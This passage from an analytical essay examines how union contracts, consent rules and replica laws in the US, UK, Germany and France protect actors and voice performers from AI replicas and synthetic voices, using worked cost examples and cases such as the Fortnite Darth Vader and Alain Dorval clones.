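The two sides instead agreed on a principle "strongly favoring human performances". Producers state that they do not intend to cast a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless doing so brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must notify the union and negotiate before using one. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek more in damages than a human actor would have earned.

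The synthetic performer must bring significant additional value even compared with a digital replica. For example, if falling from a burning building would kill a human, a producer could use a replica of a real actor instead of a synthetic performer, and the actor would have to consent and be paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetic performers can do nearly the same things, so he expects this comparison to rule out most uses. A producer might have a better case if the character is itself artificial.

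But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's sources. The biggest question is whether saving money counts. The commercials contract says it can't be the main reason, but the Association of Talent Agents' summary of the film contract mentions no such rule. A producer could argue that a cheaper character leaves more money for the rest of the film. The union would reply that almost every synthetic performer would then pass the test, which would defeat its purpose.

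The threat of arbitration may deter producers less than a tax would have. Suppose a human actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic one $5,000. A $50,000 tax would raise the cost of the synthetic performer to $55,000, and the producer would hire the human. Without the tax, if an arbitrator would award $100,000 when the union won, the synthetic performer would have the lower expected cost unless the producer thought the union had more than a 45% chance of winning.

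The calculation leaves out delay. Crabtree-Ireland expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month, and holding up a large production that long could cost more than paying the actor. He also argues that uncertainty deters studios, because they can't know what an arbitrator will decide. That is probably true for the first few cases. But if an early ruling favours a producer, other studios will have a better idea of what they can do, and the union may have to wait until 2030 to renegotiate the rule.

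As in commercials, a character with a human voice doesn't count as synthetic. A studio could therefore avoid the rules on synthetic performers by hiring a voice actor for a generated face, and the actor who might have appeared on screen would still lose the work.

### Equity's scanning ballot and its deal with British producers

British film and television actors had no AI protections in their main union agreement until at least the middle of 2026. Equity negotiates that agreement with Pact, the producers' association. In December 2025, during the talks, Equity asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win AI protections. Of those who voted, 99.6% said yes. According to Screen Daily, turnout was 75% of the 7,746 performers who had worked under the agreement since 2021, or about 5,800 people.

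The vote was only indicative, and IBC noted that Equity would have needed a statutory ballot before it could legally call on members to refuse scans. The vote still seems to have helped. Pact improved its offer, adding new wording on AI, and Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, credited the members' determination, according to the Morning Star. He warned that Equity would hold a statutory ballot if Pact didn't go far enough.

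Refusing to be scanned may become less effective, because producers can increasingly make replicas from ordinary footage. Actors could prevent that only by refusing to be filmed at all, so contract terms matter more than control over scanning.

Equity used SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract as a benchmark. It sent a delegation to Los Angeles in April, according to The Canary (2026), and after the American deal it said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", as Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* reported. On November 16, 2026, Equity recommended that almost 8,000 members accept an offer from Pact, with voting open until November 30. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reported that Fleming called the offer's AI provisions "the best" in the business. If members accepted the offer, it will run from January 2027 to the end of 2029.

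Under the offer, producers must pay performers to use their replicas and get their permission for each project, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), which cites The Guardian. This ends "blanket consent", where an actor signs once and the producer can reuse the replica in anything. Producers must also limit access to replicas. The strike clause bans using a replica "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). The clause closely matches the American wording.

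Equity had asked for a rule requiring performers' informed consent before anyone trains AI on their work, but it told members that the offer contains no explicit protection of this kind. American film actors at least get notice of some training licences.

The offer would also raise ordinary pay, which would affect any replica fee that producers base on the cost of hiring the actor. The minimum fee for films with budgets above £50 million would rise by 24.1% over three years, and the minimum for television by 9%. A television actor's first fee would cover ten years of broadcasts instead of 15, so further payments would start sooner.

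Equity won a stronger promise on consent in a smaller agreement. In June 2026, its members approved terms for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. Under those terms, producers must get a performer's informed consent before they digitally recreate or reuse a performance.

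## Do consent-and-compensation rules protect the people who are copied?

Consent-and-compensation rules work best for performers whom buyers specifically want and who can afford to refuse. The rules protect performers much less if they need the job, can't find the copies or can't pay a lawyer. They do almost nothing for people who lose work to someone else's replica, because the producer doesn't need their consent.

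The case for the rules is still good. A consent rule respects both Victoria Lynn Carroll's choice to rent out her voice and Shen Anyu's decision not to sell his. A ban on replicas would have cost Carroll $4,500 a month, and free copying cost Shen most of his income.

The rules also discourage replicas that do more harm than good. For example, a replica might save a producer $300 but cost the performer $1,000 in lost work. A producer who can copy her for free will do so, leaving the two of them $700 worse off overall. If the producer needs her consent, she will refuse anything below $1,000 and keep the job. If the replica would save $3,000 instead, they can agree on a fee between $1,000 and $3,000 that leaves both better off.

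This reasoning assumes that she can afford to refuse and will find out if the producer copies her anyway. It also leaves out everyone outside the deal.

### Signing to keep the job

In January 2026, German voice actors began refusing to work for Netflix, according to heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*. Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) reported that they objected to a contract clause that lets the company train AI on their dubbing recordings. The German voice actors' association, VDS, which represents about 600 performers, supported the boycott. Netflix warned that it would release titles in Germany with subtitles instead of dubbing if the actors kept refusing to work, according to Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing*.

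The clause is formally a request for consent, but an actor who won't sign can lose the role to someone who will. In the animated series *Stranger Things: Tales from '85*, Peter Flechtner no longer dubs Hopper. Galaxus, a retailer's online magazine, gives this as an example of Netflix replacing a familiar voice actor with a non-union one.

Signing can be sensible for each actor even if it is bad for all of them. Suppose a role pays €1,500 and a good synthetic voice would cost the actor €20,000 in later work. If Netflix can train the voice on her colleagues' recordings, her refusal might reduce the chance of that loss by only one percentage point, so she would give up €1,500 to reduce her expected loss by €200.

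Performers' organisations disagree about how to respond. The actors' union BFFS had already negotiated an agreement with Netflix in the summer of 2025, which BFFS (2026) says is meant to provide a reliable legal framework for combining human creativity with AI in dubbing. A law firm hired by VDS concluded that central clauses of Netflix's new contract were invalid and criticised a general clause in the BFFS agreement. BFFS attacked VDS in turn and warned that the boycott could have unforeseeable consequences, according to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*.

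French actors raised the same problem in February 2026, when 4,000 of them signed an appeal for protection from AI, according to Adami's *IA : 4000 comédiennes et comédiens tirent la sonnette d'alarme* (2026). Adami, which collects royalties for French performers, supported the appeal. The signatories included well-known film actors, but they wrote that hundreds of lesser-known artists "can't afford to refuse a contract", Dawn reported.

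One remedy is to keep hiring separate from consent to AI training. VDS wants a guarantee that actors who refuse will suffer no professional disadvantage, but this would be hard to enforce because a studio can always say it preferred another voice. Terms that a performer can't sign away would be more reliable, since she wouldn't have to risk the job to get them. Wolters Kluwer lists three such terms that policymakers have explored: mandatory fair pay, a duty to tell performers how a company uses their work, and reversion, which returns rights to the performer. British law currently lets performers hand over their economic rights with no way of getting them back.

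### Copies that nobody reports

Françoise Cadol recorded the French voice of Lara Croft in the *Tomb Raider* video games from 1996 to 2008. AP's *Is AI a threat to jobs?* reports that she learned somebody had cloned her voice when upset fans began messaging her within minutes of a game update.

Most of the people in the known cases, such as Shen Anyu and the Beijing voice actor Yin, found out by chance that they had been copied. A narrator who has no fans, and whose clone reads safety videos inside a company, may never find out. The known cases are therefore probably a small and unrepresentative sample.

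A person who discovers that she has been copied must still sue, win and collect damages. Suppose a company saves $1,900 by cloning a narrator's voice instead of hiring her. If there is a 30% chance that she finds out, a 25% chance that she then sues, an 80% chance that she wins and a 50% chance that the company has the money to pay, she has a 3% chance of collecting anything. Damages of $25,000, the amount the NO FAKES bill sets for a company, would then cost the company $750 on average. Leaving aside legal costs, damages would have to exceed about $63,000 before copying her stopped being profitable.

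Producers who use cloned voices may also be outside the actor's country, which makes it very difficult for actors to block them, one interviewee told AP.

The best solution is to shift detection and enforcement away from the individual. SAG-AFTRA's video game contract already does some of this by requiring companies to report which characters used replicas. According to heise online, VDS was preparing a complaint to the data protection authority about Netflix's contract. If the authority takes up such a complaint, actors don't have to pay for their own lawsuits.

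A performer could also look for unauthorised clones of her voice on voice marketplaces, using the kind of voice search that ElevenLabs offers its customers. The results would include people who naturally sound like her, and the search would miss voices that a company keeps on its own computers.

### Workers outside union contracts and replica laws

Low pay makes it hard for people to enforce their rights individually. In a question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a French MP said that AI threatened the jobs of nearly 15,000 people in dubbing. Total gross pay in the sector was a little over €210 million in 2023. If those two figures cover the same people, average pay was about €14,000 a year, so a lawsuit costing €10,000 would use up most of a year's dubbing income.

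Wolters Kluwer argues that performers can usually sustain their careers only if they have family money or another well-paid skill. Performers with neither are the least able to turn down a bad contract.

People outside a union can weaken the protection of those inside it, as the replacement of Flechtner shows. Many buyers, such as self-published authors who pick a voice from a website, are not employers in the ordinary sense, so a union has nobody to bargain with.

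General laws solve part of this problem by protecting people who are neither famous nor unionised, as Tennessee's ELVIS Act and China's Civil Code do. Legislatures could also extend a union's minimum terms to companies that never signed the contract. Neither step would much help an engineer whose employer uses her code reviews to build an AI replica of her skills, because most replica laws cover only voices and faces.

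### Voices that need nobody's consent

A company that can't get one person's consent can use someone similar instead. In 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson disputed OpenAI's use of a chatbot voice that sounded much like hers, after she had refused to let the company use her own. Wolters Kluwer describes the voice as based on an unknown actress. If that actress agreed and was paid, OpenAI would have satisfied a consent rule and still got a voice like Johansson's without paying Johansson.

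A producer can use a synthetic voice without even that actress's agreement. In the earlier audiobook example, an ordinary narrator's replica and a good synthetic voice were each worth $2,700 a book to a producer. If a law guaranteed the narrator $500 each time her replica read a book, the producer would use the synthetic voice and she would get nothing. A star could still collect the $500 because her replica was worth $1,800 more than the synthetic voice, so the rule is most valuable to people who already have the strongest bargaining position.

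Unions have tried to close this gap with charges on synthetic performers and limits on their use. If the "significant additional value" test in SAG-AFTRA's 2026 film contract proves weak, members will have to rely on arbitration, because the union cannot strike over AI until 2030, according to RedShark News (2026).

Another approach is to require consent and payment for training, since even an invented voice comes from recordings of real people. The payments might be tiny, though. Suppose someone supplied 100 of the 5 million hours of recordings (0.002%) behind a system like Alibaba's. If the company earned $10 million from the system and shared a tenth of that among the speakers in proportion to the hours they recorded, she would get $20.

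Refusing to supply recordings could work better in a small market. German dubbing relies on a limited number of trained performers, and Netflix is risking a boycott over their recordings, which suggests that other German speech is less useful to it.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

James Earl Jones voiced Darth Vader in the *Star Wars* films. Before his death in 2024, he signed a deal letting the voice-cloning company Respeecher use his archived recordings, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

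On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added Vader to its online game *Fortnite*. Players could ask him questions aloud, and he answered in Jones's voice with lines that AI generated on the spot. Epic Games (2025) thanked Jones's estate and published a statement of support from his family, who said he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing the voice. Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, said that Epic had consulted closely with the family.

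The family's consent was unusually clear, but it gave them little control over what the replica said. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that on the first day, a player swore at the AI Vader, it swore back, and Epic hurried to fix it.

Other actors had imitated Jones's Vader in video games. On May 19, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge for these actors and its other members against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. The union said publicly that it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas. It objected that Llama had replaced performers' work, including the work of actors who used to match Vader's "rhythm and tone", without giving notice or bargaining over terms.

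The union relied on labour law rather than anyone's right of publicity, and filed the charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to bargain collectively. IPWatchdog's *SAG-AFTRA Says Fortnite's Use of AI Instead of Actors Is Unfair* (2025) identifies the two provisions involved. One forbids employers to interfere with workers' rights to organise, and the other forbids them to refuse to bargain with their workers' union. The union accused Llama of unilaterally changing working conditions by using AI voices "to replace bargaining unit work", meaning work covered by the union contract, according to Game Informer's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games* (2025). The law firm Proskauer also saw the dispute as being about the failure to bargain rather than the technology.

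The board never ruled on this argument. On July 16, 2025, it approved the union's request to withdraw the charge and closed the case, according to NLRB's *Llama Productions LLC* (2025). The same day, it approved the withdrawal of a charge against another game-industry employer, according to NLRB's *Formosa Interactive, LLC and Formosa Ocean Post, LLC* (2024). Union members had approved their new video game contract a few days earlier, and the union probably dropped both charges as part of settling the wider dispute. But neither the union nor Epic had explained the Vader withdrawal when news of it spread at the end of July, according to Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025).

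It is also unclear how much work the imitators lost. No actor could have talked live with every *Fortnite* player, so no one would have been hired to say most of what the replica said. But if Epic would otherwise have hired an imitator to record 500 fixed lines, that person lost a recording session, and paying Jones's estate did not compensate them. The new contract's minimum rates for replicas don't solve this, because the money goes to the person copied.

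The union's argument would have protected people whom consent rules leave out, because a duty to bargain covers the whole group of workers, regardless of whose voice the company copied. But it helps only where a union represents the workers, and American law requires the two sides to negotiate in good faith, not to agree. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, finds a similar basis in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects workers' rights to information, consultation and collective bargaining.

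Epic has since opened the technology to people who build their own *Fortnite* games. Its Conversations feature, announced in April 2026, lets them add talking AI characters using tools from companies including ElevenLabs.

### Alain Dorval's French Stallone

Alain Dorval dubbed Sylvester Stallone into French for almost 50 years, starting with the first *Rocky* film in 1976. After Dorval died in February 2024, the French culture minister, Rachida Dati, recalled that he had also campaigned for performers' rights in his union.

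The distributor Lumiere Ventures then acquired the French rights to Stallone's thriller *Armor*. Another actor had already recorded the French version when Lumiere asked ElevenLabs to try converting the recording into Dorval's voice. ElevenLabs said Dorval's family was taking part "at no cost" and would decide whether and how anyone used the result.

In January 2025, ElevenLabs announced on social media that it had recreated Dorval's voice. *When Sylvester Stallone's French dubbing artist died, AI recreated his voice* (Guy, 2025) reported that his daughter, Aurore Bergé, a minister in the French government, replied that she had agreed only to a trial and had never approved its publication. Lëtzebuerger Journal's *When AI brings voices back to life* said the trailer was unconvincing and angered fans and the French media. An actors' representative called the attempt a "provocation" because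 unions were negotiating limits on AI in dubbing.

Michel Vigné, who had dubbed Stallone before, was to voice him in the French release, according to Slator's *Off-Screen Drama Pits AI Dubbing Against French Voice Actors*. Requiring the family's consent seems to have helped a living actor keep the role, though the poor trailer and the public anger may have mattered just as much. But if the family had liked the AI version, they could have approved it without his agreement.

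The *Armor* session wasn't at risk because the recording already existed. The bigger threat was to work on the next film, for which a distributor might hire any competent actor at a lower fee and put Dorval's voice over the performance. Heirs may reasonably want a tribute more than a fee, but the family's decision to charge nothing made that threat worse because living actors have to compete with that price.

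### What the alternatives would cost

Several other policies could cover people whom individual consent does not. A hypothetical audiobook market makes them easier to compare. Human narrators used to read all 1,000 titles a year for $2,000 each. Now they read 100, licensed replicas of famous narrators read 200, and synthetic voices read 700. A synthetic reading costs $100. Displaced narrators can earn $1,500 from other work in the time a book used to take, so each lost book leaves them $500 worse off.

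| Policy | Who gets the money | Yearly cost to producers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy of $500 on each AI-read book | Narrators as a group | $450,000 | Also charges for books nobody would have paid a person to read |
| Minimum fee of $500 for each book a replica reads | The people copied | Up to $100,000 | Makes synthetic voices more attractive |
| Time limit on licences | The people copied, again at each renewal | Depends on the renewal fee | Worth little if substitutes are cheap by then |
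| Ban on permanent transfer | The people copied, over a longer period | Depends on the licences that replace a sale | A long exclusive licence can have nearly the same effect |
| Rule that people must read 20% of titles | Working narrators | $190,000 | Pays for readings that producers would not choose |
| Label on AI readings | Nobody directly | Very little | Helps only if listeners care |

The levy would fully compensate the displaced narrators, and producers would still save $1,400 on each synthetic reading. This is possible because the narrators have other jobs to go to. If they could find no other work, the fund would need $2,000 a book, more than the $1,900 a producer saves. Producers would then have no reason to use synthetic voices, and the levy would act as a ban.

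The staffing rule moves another 100 books to human readers at an extra cost of $1,900 each, or $190,000 in total. Narrators gain only $50,000 of that, since they give up other work to do the reading. A levy that raised the same amount could give them nearly all of it. But a staffing rule helps much more if the narrators have no other work, and it gives newcomers the first jobs they need to show how good they are, which a levy does not.

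A levy large enough to matter could be expensive. French dubbing companies had a turnover of €650–700 million in 2023. If AI eliminated half of the €210 million in pay, replacing the lost pay would take about 15% or 16% of turnover, or more if cheap AI dubbing reduced turnover.

Smaller funds are easier to win. The 2023 Hollywood strike settlement created one that moves $40 million a year in revenue from hit shows to actors, according to eNCA's *Actors union explains AI guardrails in strike deal*. The fund isn't meant to compensate for displacement, but for a sense of scale, it would come to $250 a year each if divided equally among SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members.

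Any fund also has to decide who lost work to AI. The musicians' fund of the 1940s avoided the question by paying for concerts, so some of the money did not reach the people who had lost their jobs. A modern fund could use past earnings records, but these would leave out newcomers who never got their first booking.

France has a possible starting point for staffing rules in a June 1961 decree that regulates the dubbing of foreign films. According to the Assemblée nationale, an MP has asked the government to modernise the rules because of AI, citing the Dorval clone and a petition with more than 150,000 signatures. A foreign studio that wanted a large audience in France would find it hard to avoid rules that apply when a film is released there. According to the question about dubbing jobs, 85% of the foreign films seen in French cinemas are dubbed.

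Time limits and bans on permanent transfer mainly protect people from their own early mistakes, by giving a young performer a second chance to negotiate. They provide no compensation to the *Fortnite* imitators or to Vigné.

Besides informing listeners, labels could help performers and unions search for unauthorised uses, if each label had to name the person copied and the licence. A company already copying people illegally might leave the label off, but it would be easier to prove that a label was missing than that a voice was copied without permission.

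### Cheaper work and established names

All these policies make AI work more expensive, and some of that cost falls on audiences and newcomers. ElevenLabs argues that AI dubbing lets more people enjoy films in their own language. A levy of $500 a book might have stopped Simon Patrick from turning his daughter's novels into audiobooks, even though no narrator lost a job because he made them.

Protection can also favour people who are already famous. Consent rules gave the heirs of Jones and Dorval control over voices that audiences had known for decades, while the actors hoping to take over those roles got no rights. A minimum fee stops an unknown narrator from licensing her voice cheaply to get noticed. Overly broad voice rights would hurt newcomers who sound like a star.

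But audiences don't automatically get the savings. Marciniak points out that firms with market power may keep more of the gains from AI. In the audiobook example, producers save $1,900 on each synthetic reading, but listeners benefit only if competition forces producers to cut prices or publish more titles. Where one platform dominates, a levy might come mostly out of its profits.

A levy based on revenue would be easier on newcomers than a flat fee. At 5%, the levy on a book that earned $300 would be $15. But it would have raised almost nothing so far. If AI narration really accounted for only 0.03% of American audiobook revenue in 2025, the levy would have raised about $36,500 nationwide that year, roughly the cost of 18 human-read books at $2,000 each.
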